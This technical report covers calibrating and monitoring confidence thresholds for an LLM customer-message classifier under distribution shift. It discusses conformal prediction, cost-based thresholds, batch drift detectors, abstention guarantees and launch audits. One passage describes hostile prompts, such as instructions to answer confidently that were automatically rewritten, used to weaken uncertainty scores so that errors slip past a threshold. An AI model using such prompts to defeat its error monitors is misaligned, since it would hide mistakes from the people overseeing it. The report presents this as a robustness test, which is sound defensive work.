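If employees can label a few hundred Indian messages, the simplest repair is to compute the threshold from those messages alone. The ordinary guarantee then applies to new messages from the same source. With 500 independent examples, long-run coverage will be between about 87% and 93% in roughly 95 cases out of 100. But this coverage is an average, so the classifier can still fail often on a particular group of messages.

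Audited conformal prediction uses the new labels to find that group. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) split the labelled new examples into two parts. They train an audit model on the first part to predict whether the original classifier's top label is right. The audit model can use the input, the classifier's confidence, or the distance from the training data. They then calibrate the sets on the second part in one of two ways.

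The first way replaces the classifier's probabilities. The top label gets the audit model's estimate $\hat r$, and the other labels share the remaining $1-\hat r$, for instance in proportion to their original probabilities. Suppose the audit model has learned that the classifier often mislabels messages about Indian payment systems, and it gives the UPI message an $\hat r$ of 0.40. The probability for account access drops from 0.97 to 0.40, and the probabilities for the other three teams rise from 0.01 to 0.20 each. With a LAC cut-off of 0.15, the set grows from one label to all four.

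The second way keeps the original probabilities but sets different thresholds for messages with high and low audit scores. In its simplest form, a message with $\hat r$ of at most 0.7 gets a threshold computed from the labelled messages that scored 0.7 or less. This guarantees 90% coverage in each group as defined by the audit model. For messages that truly are unreliable, the guarantee weakens as the audit model makes more mistakes. If unreliable messages make up 20% of traffic and the audit model puts 2% of all messages in the wrong group, the guaranteed coverage for unreliable messages falls from 90% to 79%.

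Zhou and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and images, not on text. In one experiment, 90% of the tissue images came from the hospital where the classifier had trained and 10% from another. Every method reached 90% coverage on average, because all were calibrated on labelled examples of the mixture. Standard conformal sets still covered too few of the images on which the classifier was unreliable, and rescaling the probabilities with a temperature did not solve this. The audited versions covered more of these images without making the sets much larger on average. Retraining the classifier on the new labels also helped but produced needlessly large sets, especially when labels were scarce. The experiments used between 200 and 5,000 labelled examples. An audit model learns from the classifier's errors, so 200 messages with 20 errors would leave it few to learn from once the shop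 had set some messages aside for calibration.

| Method | What has to be true | Data needed from the new setting | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest threshold across settings | Only the listed settings change | None, as old labelled examples can run again | Somewhat larger sets |
| Domain-shift-aware weighting | Similar prompts have similar true-label scores in both places | A batch of unlabelled prompts | Larger sets and a guarantee of unknown strength |
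| Selective conformal uncertainty | Messages with familiar entropy also have familiar true-label scores | Only the new message | Unanswered messages |
| New threshold from new labels | The labelled messages represent future ones | At least nine labels at 10% error, preferably hundreds | Labelling |
| Audited conformal prediction | The same, and the classifier's failures follow a pattern | Hundreds of labels or more | Labelling and a second model |

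Reweighting and refusal are temporary measures for the shop until employees have labelled some Indian messages. Even a small labelled sample can also show whether either has worked.

### Whether set size becomes a better flag for errors

Restoring average coverage does little to make set size better at flagging individual errors, because a new threshold only moves the cut-off. If the LAC cut-off drops from 0.20 to 0.05, the ambiguous message with probabilities (0.48, 0.30, 0.15, 0.07) goes from two labels to four. The UPI message, with only 0.01 on each of the other teams, still gets one label. Set sizes may become more informative if the old threshold left many sets empty. But in the image tests by Chau and colleagues, set size ranked errors less well than the MSP at every error level, even without shift.

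*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) shows that small sets can be unsafe even when average coverage is on target. Across 24 combinations of model, language, probability type and error level, coverage was within 0.006 of its target. Yet at 90% coverage, single-option sets from one model, Qwen, contained the right answer for only 84% of the English questions and 71% of the Arabic ones. Temperature scaling raised these figures to 87% and 78%. Sets that listed every option always contained the right answer, which helped bring the average up to 90%. Coverage also varied by subject, from 78% for surgery questions in Arabic to 96% in the best subjects.

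Kumar and colleagues found a better result in 2023, possibly because fewer of their sets listed every option. Their one-option sets had close to 90% coverage in most subjects, and coverage was similar at every set size. When coverage is this even, set size can be a useful flag for errors, because the top answer is right about 90% of the time in one-option sets and usually less often in larger ones. Whether set size is useful depends on the model and the questions, and you can't tell from average coverage.

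Declining unusual questions improves the one-option sets only slightly. Wang and colleagues tested this filter on medical entrance exam questions with a permitted error of 34%, scoring answers by how often the model sampled them. The error rate of one-option sets fell from 33.9% to 30.3%, which is within the limit but still leaves about three in ten of these sets wrong.

On average, prediction sets do get larger when information is missing. Nechita (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Complex Fact-Checking with Large Language Models*, asked two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, to sort more than 10,000 political claims into the six verdicts used by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. When the models were given PolitiFact's article on the claim, the sets were small enough to help a human fact-checker. Without the article, the sets typically contained both true and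 false verdicts, which a fact-checker could take as a sign that the model lacks evidence. But if the threshold were set on claims with articles and the model then had to work without them, the sets might stay small and miss the right verdict, as happened with the borrowed psychology threshold.

Of the three methods designed for changed text, only audited conformal prediction adds information about where the classifier makes mistakes. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, its sets were larger on unreliable inputs and smaller on reliable ones. Standard sets had the right coverage on average but too little on the unreliable inputs. The experiments measured coverage and set size, but not how well set size ranks errors. The audit score would probably rank errors better than set size does, because it produces fewer ties. A shop that has trained an audit model could therefore try the audit score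 instead of the MSP when deciding which messages to check first.

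## Setting thresholds and monitoring them in deployment

To act on a confidence score, the shop has to pick a threshold. An employee checks every message that scores below it, and the rest go straight to a team. Suppose, as before, that a misrouted message costs £10 and a check costs £1, and that employees correct every error they see. The shop tries four thresholds on 2,000 labelled British messages, of which the classifier misrouted 100:

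| Threshold | Checks | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100 | 50 | £600 |
| 0.80 | 180 | 32 | £500 |
| 0.90 | 270 | 20 | £470 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 10 | £600 |

The total cost is lowest at a threshold of 0.90. Moving to 0.95 would catch ten more errors but take 230 more checks, so the shop would spend £23 on checks to catch each error that costs £10. This method counts errors directly, so it works even when the scores are poor estimates of probability. The shop should write down the two costs before it looks at the table, because it could justify almost any threshold by choosing them afterwards.

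The shop then freezes the threshold, along with the model version, prompt and sampling settings that produced the scores. It tests the frozen threshold once on labelled messages from a shift it did not use to choose that threshold.

### A day of 10,000 messages

Suppose the classifier receives 9,000 familiar messages and 1,000 unfamiliar ones in a day. It gets 5% of the familiar messages wrong and 40% of the unfamiliar ones. At the frozen threshold, the gate flags 80% of the errors on familiar text but only 35% of those on unfamiliar text, along with 10% of the correct answers in each group.

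| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors | 450 | 400 | 850 |
| Errors caught | 360 | 140 | 500 |
| Correct answers flagged | 855 | 60 | 915 |
| Sent to review | 1,215 | 200 | 1,415 |
| Errors missed | 90 | 260 | 350 |
| Accepted | 7,785 | 800 | 8,585 |
| Error rate among accepted | 1.2% | 32.5% | 4.1% |

The shop chose the threshold to catch 80% of errors, but it catches 59%. A manager who sees only the overall error rate of 4.1% might still be satisfied, although nearly a third of the accepted unfamiliar messages go to the wrong team. If unfamiliar messages grew to 3,000 of the 10,000, the overall error rate would rise to 10%, even with no change in how the gate handles familiar or unfamiliar messages.

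At these costs, checking accepted messages saves more than it costs wherever more than 10% of them are wrong. Checking the 800 accepted unfamiliar messages would cost £800 and save £2,600, while checking the 7,785 familiar ones would cost £7,785 and save £900.

No choice of threshold could have made this gate safe on unfamiliar text without many more reviews. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of messages that any system must decline if its error rate is $\mu$ and the permitted error rate among accepted answers is $\alpha$:

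$$\text{share declined} \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

For $\mu = 0.40$ and $\alpha = 0.10$, the minimum share to review is 0.30/0.90, or one third. Even with a perfect signal, which flags only errors, the shop has to review 334 of the 1,000 messages before the error rate among the rest falls to 10%. The gate sent 200 to review. The shop can therefore label a small random sample of new text to estimate $\mu$ and check whether it can review enough messages to meet a target before it compares any signals.

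### Thresholds that move between datasets

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, measured how far a threshold misses its target when the questions change. They tested 19 uncertainty methods on Llama 3 8B, and the 16 that need no access to internal states on GPT-4o-mini. They set thresholds on 500 questions and applied them to 1,000 others, repeating each experiment five times. The target was recall, the share of wrong answers that the method flags. For every target $r$ from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.001, they recorded the achieved recall $\hat r$ and averaged the gap:

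$$\text{average recall error} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} |r - \hat r|.$$

The table gives the errors, in percentage points, for tests on TriviaQA with thresholds set on TriviaQA itself, on real Google queries (Natural Questions) and on school mathematics problems (GSM8K). For comparison, a threshold that flags everything, or nothing, at every target has an average error of 50 points.

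| Method | Llama: TriviaQA | Google queries | Maths | GPT-4o-mini: TriviaQA | Google queries | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| MARS | 3.5 | 2.5 | 7.7 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Length-normalised probability | 3.0 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| LARS | 3.5 | 11.7 | 13.0 | 4.8 | 12.5 | 28.9 |
| P(True) | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 | 12.3 | 16.3 | 20.0 |
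| Stated confidence | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 | 8.4 | 13.1 | 14.2 |

On Llama, P(True) was as accurate as semantic entropy when the threshold came from the same dataset, but its error was more than three times as large when the threshold came from mathematics. Only four methods kept their error below 10 points in every setting: semantic entropy, MARS (a sequence probability that gives more weight to the tokens that answer the question) and two versions of eccentricity, which measures how spread out the sampled answers are. LARS, a small network, had an error of 28.9 points on GPT-4o-mini with thresholds from mathematics, even though it was trained on labelled examples from all three datasets.

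These averages understate how far thresholds miss the targets people choose, because the gap has to shrink near 0% and 100% recall. A method with an average error of 7 points may miss an 80% target by more. The measure also doesn't distinguish falling short of the target from exceeding it, although catching 70% of errors is worse for customers than catching 90%. Nor does it count how many correct answers the threshold flags.

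Bakman and colleagues also changed the prompts and measured how well each method still ranked answers. One or two typos in a question made little difference. Earlier conversation also made little difference, except to one method based on attention patterns. Hostile prompts weakened the rankings more. For Llama, they added an instruction to answer confidently and without hesitation. For GPT-4o-mini, they used an automated search that rewrote such an instruction 15 times and kept the version that most weakened three of the methods. On GPT-4o-mini, scores based on token probabilities worsened most, while agreement between sampled answers was less affected. The test measured only ranking, and a prompt that raises every score equally would leave the ranking intact but still push errors over a fixed threshold. The shop should therefore add such instructions to some labelled messages and count how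 many errors pass.

Combining scores improved the ranking. Bakman and colleagues used 100 labelled questions to convert each method's score into an estimated probability of being correct, then fitted a linear model to combine the estimates. On Llama, the combined score had a prediction-rejection ratio of 0.82 for TriviaQA and 0.75 for mathematics, against 0.78 and 0.72 for the best single method. Averaging the raw scores gave only 0.66 and 0.44, because the methods use different scales, and a decision tree did even worse. However, the 100 questions came from the same dataset as the test, so the gain may not hold on data from a different distribution. Computing all the scores also requires repeated samples, extra prompts and access to the model's internal states.

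### Screening batches before single messages

Since a threshold can fail on a whole source of text, the shop can add a check before it, as Zheng and colleagues recommended after their tests on financial text. This check examines a batch, such as an hour of messages from one country's website, and holds it for people to handle if it looks unfamiliar. The shop then applies the confidence threshold to the batches that pass.

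Saeed and colleagues tested several detectors that could serve as the first stage. One is CUSUM, a running total of how far each new value exceeds its usual level:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad \text{alarm when } S_t > h.$$

Here $z_t$ is the value in standard deviations above its average, $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation, and $h$ is the alarm level. With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, messages that are all two standard deviations further from the training data than usual add 1.5 each and set off the alarm at the fourth message.

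Another detector ignores the text and counts predicted labels. If a normal window of 50 messages has 20 for billing, 15 for delivery, 10 for returns and 5 for account access, and a new window has 12, 10, 22 and 6, the chi-squared statistic is

$$\frac{8^2}{20}+\frac{5^2}{15}+\frac{12^2}{10}+\frac{1^2}{5} = 19.5.$$

A single test at the 5% level uses a limit of 7.8. A detector that checks window after window needs a higher limit, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. Saeed and colleagues set their limits by simulation.

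Each of their test streams had 200 familiar items followed by 200 shifted ones. The table shows the percentage of streams in which each detector raised an alarm with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.

| Detector | New subject | Half the requests fit no listed label | Changed label frequencies | Altered answer options | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on MSP | 97 | 94 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| CUSUM on distance from familiar text | 98 | 98 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
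| Chi-squared on predicted labels | 94 | 98 | 99 | 64 | 10 |

The distance detector picked up a new subject after about 11 items, but it missed every change in label frequencies because each message still looked ordinary. The label counts caught nearly all of those changes, after about 36 items, but also raised false alarms in 10% of unchanged streams, twice the intended rate. An alarm can also go off when errors have not increased. The changed label frequencies did not lower the model's overall accuracy, and a surge of returns after a sale could set off the same alarm in the shop. When a batch is held, employees should therefore label about 50 randomly chosen messages from it and release the batch if the classifier classified them well.

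The first stage cannot replace the second. A score based on distance alone had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.54 for errors, so it can't pick out the wrong answers within a batch. The first stage also misses unfamiliar messages scattered among familiar ones. Suppose 800 of the day's 1,000 unfamiliar messages come through the Indian website and 200 come from British customers asking about smart speakers. Holding the Indian batch sends 800 messages to review. The confidence gate flags 40 of the other 200 and misses 52 of their errors, plus the usual 90 on familiar text. Reviews rise from 1,415 to 2,055, missed errors fall from 350 to 142, and the total cost falls from £4,915 to £3,475.

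Both stages miss confident errors on text that looks ordinary. Saeed and colleagues tried switching to a stricter threshold after an alarm. On MMLU exam questions, the share of streams that exceeded the 10% error limit fell only from 100% to 84% for the larger model. Neither stage detects when the right labels change but the messages do not.

### Abstention rules with an error guarantee

A threshold that did well on calibration data may have been lucky. Several recent methods allow for this and promise that the error rate among accepted answers stays below a limit $\alpha$, except with a small probability $\delta$. The simplest comes from Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*:

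1. List $K$ candidate thresholds before seeing which calibration answers are right.
2. For each one, count the accepted answers and the errors among them.
3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the error rate at confidence $1-\delta/K$.
4. Use the most permissive threshold whose upper limit is at most $\alpha$. If none passes, report that the target is unattainable.

With ten thresholds and $\delta = 0.10$, each upper limit needs 99% confidence. At a threshold of 0.90, the shop accepted 1,730 of its 2,000 calibration messages, 20 of them with errors. The observed error rate is 1.2% and the upper limit is 1.9%, so the threshold meets a 2% target. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler formula that the method also allows, gives an upper limit of 4.8%, so the threshold would not meet the same target.

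Dividing $\delta$ by $K$ matters because testing ten thresholds gives ten chances for one to look good by luck. The proof includes this correction, but the printed algorithm leaves it out and tries every calibration score as a threshold, so a developer who copies the algorithm loses the guarantee. The proof also requires calibration and future messages to be independent draws from the same source, with the model and its sampling settings fixed.

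In *COIN*, Wang, Duan and colleagues avoid the correction by starting with the strictest threshold and loosening it only while every upper limit on the error rate so far has stayed below the target. Taken literally, their formula would never return a threshold, because the strictest thresholds accept so few answers that their upper limits are close to 100%. A working version has to fix a starting threshold that accepts enough answers. In their tests, the average error rate over 100 random splits of each dataset stayed below the target, though individual splits may have exceeded it. Calibration and test questions always came from the same dataset. On trivia questions, a program marked an answer correct if it was similar enough to the reference, so the guarantee applies to the rate of answers the program marks wrong, which may differ from the true error rate.

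The published guarantee for a rule called LEC has not held up. The rule adds $1-\alpha$ for each accepted error, subtracts $\alpha$ for each accepted correct answer, and picks the loosest threshold at which the total is at most −1. The total rises and falls as the threshold loosens, so the rule tends to pick a threshold where the total is low by chance. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) constructed an exact example in which LEC exceeds its error target even though all the data are independent draws from one source.

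Their repair starts from an anchor, a threshold already shown to be safe on separate labelled data, and lets the system move only a limited distance beyond it. If the anchor accepts half of all messages with 2% errors and the target is 10%, the safety margin is 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.02), or 0.04. With 1,000 calibration messages, their less conservative certificate allows the system to accept at most 44 more of them than the roughly 500 the anchor accepts. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the error rate at the shop's chosen threshold may exceed the target.

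Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, start from the answer rate instead. They set the threshold so that the model answers, say, at least 70% of questions, which they can do without knowing the correct answers. They then use labelled examples to calculate a lower bound on accuracy among the questions it answers. If 800 of 1,000 calibration answers are right and 80% of the right ones pass the threshold, the bound is about 0.80 × 0.80/0.701, or 91%. This calculation treats the calibration accuracy of 80% as the true accuracy. With only 100 examples, the true accuracy could easily be eight points lower, so the bound is an estimate rather than a strict guarantee.

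These guarantees all depend on new text resembling the calibration text. The shop's threshold would meet its 2% limit in Britain, but the model would be wrong on 32.5% of the Indian messages accepted at the same threshold. Kotte set thresholds for a 10% limit on one dataset and applied them to another, for example from newswire to social media, and the limit failed in 14 of 16 cases. The model's error measure on the new datasets was between 40% and 84%, so meeting the limit would have required declining at least a third of the inputs in every case. Saeed and colleagues had more success with a 10% limit. On the smaller Qwen3, an MSP threshold with a guarantee on the calibration data exceeded the limit in 15 of 27 shifted tests, while a trained score that also used the margin and the number of options exceeded it in 5. On the larger model, the two methods exceeded it in 5 and 3 tests respectively.

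Kotte tested one rule that adjusts the threshold as labels arrive. It also failed in 14 of 16 cases, but the formula as printed makes the system accept more after an error, so the result is weak evidence against adaptive thresholds in general. Kotte's more useful result is a proof that if a system learns the right answer only for outputs it accepts, and the text can change in any way, no rule that ever accepts anything can guarantee the limit at all times. A monitor that also received the right answers for declined inputs stayed within the limit in all 16 cases, because it declined whatever it could not show to be safe.

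### Monitoring after launch

The shop already gets half of this feedback, because employees check every flagged message. For the other half, it needs labels on a random sample of accepted messages. The employees who label them should not see the classifier's choice or its confidence, because either could sway them.

Each domain, such as a country, product line or language, should be sampled separately. A random 300 of the day's 8,585 accepted messages would include only about 28 unfamiliar ones. Sampling 300 familiar and 50 unfamiliar messages each week tests both groups. If the 300 familiar messages contain eight or fewer errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate on familiar messages is below 5%.

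Suppose the limit for the unfamiliar group is a 10% error rate. The shop could stop automation in that domain after 10 or more errors in a weekly sample of 50 messages. A domain with a true error rate of 10% would reach that number about one week in 40, and one with a rate of 5% almost never would. At the example's 32.5%, the first sample would stop automation with a probability of about 98%. Restarting should require stronger evidence. If the shop finds no more than one error in 50 fresh messages, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 10%. Two to nine errors would be inconclusive, and the shop should then leave automation on or off as it was and take a larger sample.

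Three other events should stop automation without waiting for the weekly sample. The first is a batch alarm, which holds that batch until employees have labelled some of it. The second is a change of model, prompt, temperature or quantisation, because Doula and Mühlhäuser found that an old threshold can fail under new settings even on the same questions. The third is a missing sample, because there is no current evidence that automation is reliable in a domain nobody has checked for weeks.

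After a change, the shop reruns its labelled British messages, resets the threshold if necessary, and repeats the test on an unseen shift with fresh labels. Providers sometimes update a rented model without notice. The shop could detect many such updates without new labels by running the same few hundred old messages every day and comparing the scores with the previous day's.

### Acceptance criteria

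An outside reviewer should be able to check each of these points from records, without trusting the developer's summary:

1. A dated file lists the model version, prompt, temperature, number format, score formula, threshold and assumed costs, and it is older than the final test results.
2. The final test includes at least one shift that nobody used to choose the signal or the threshold, and no customer appears in both the calibration and the test data.
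3. Every domain has its own counts of errors caught, errors missed, correct answers flagged and messages accepted. A rule that declines everything breaks no error limit, so the answer rate must appear beside the error rate.
4. In every automated domain, the upper 95% limit on the error rate among accepted messages is below the stated maximum. With a maximum of 5%, the example gate passes in Britain, with 20 errors in 1,730, and fails on unfamiliar text, with 260 in 800.
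5. The signal beats the plain MSP on the unseen shift, by a margin whose interval excludes zero, or the developer uses the MSP.
6. Any claimed guarantee names the source of text it covers, who or what decided which answers were wrong, its confidence level, and whether it applies to this threshold or to an average over many.
7. The developer has rerun the test with reworded messages and with instructions to sound confident, and has reported how many errors crossed the threshold.
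8. In a drill, the reviewer feeds in a batch of messages known to be unfamiliar, and the system raises the alarm and passes them to people within the promised number of messages.
9. The log shows the date and result of every weekly sample, every change of settings and every stop, and names the person who approved each restart.
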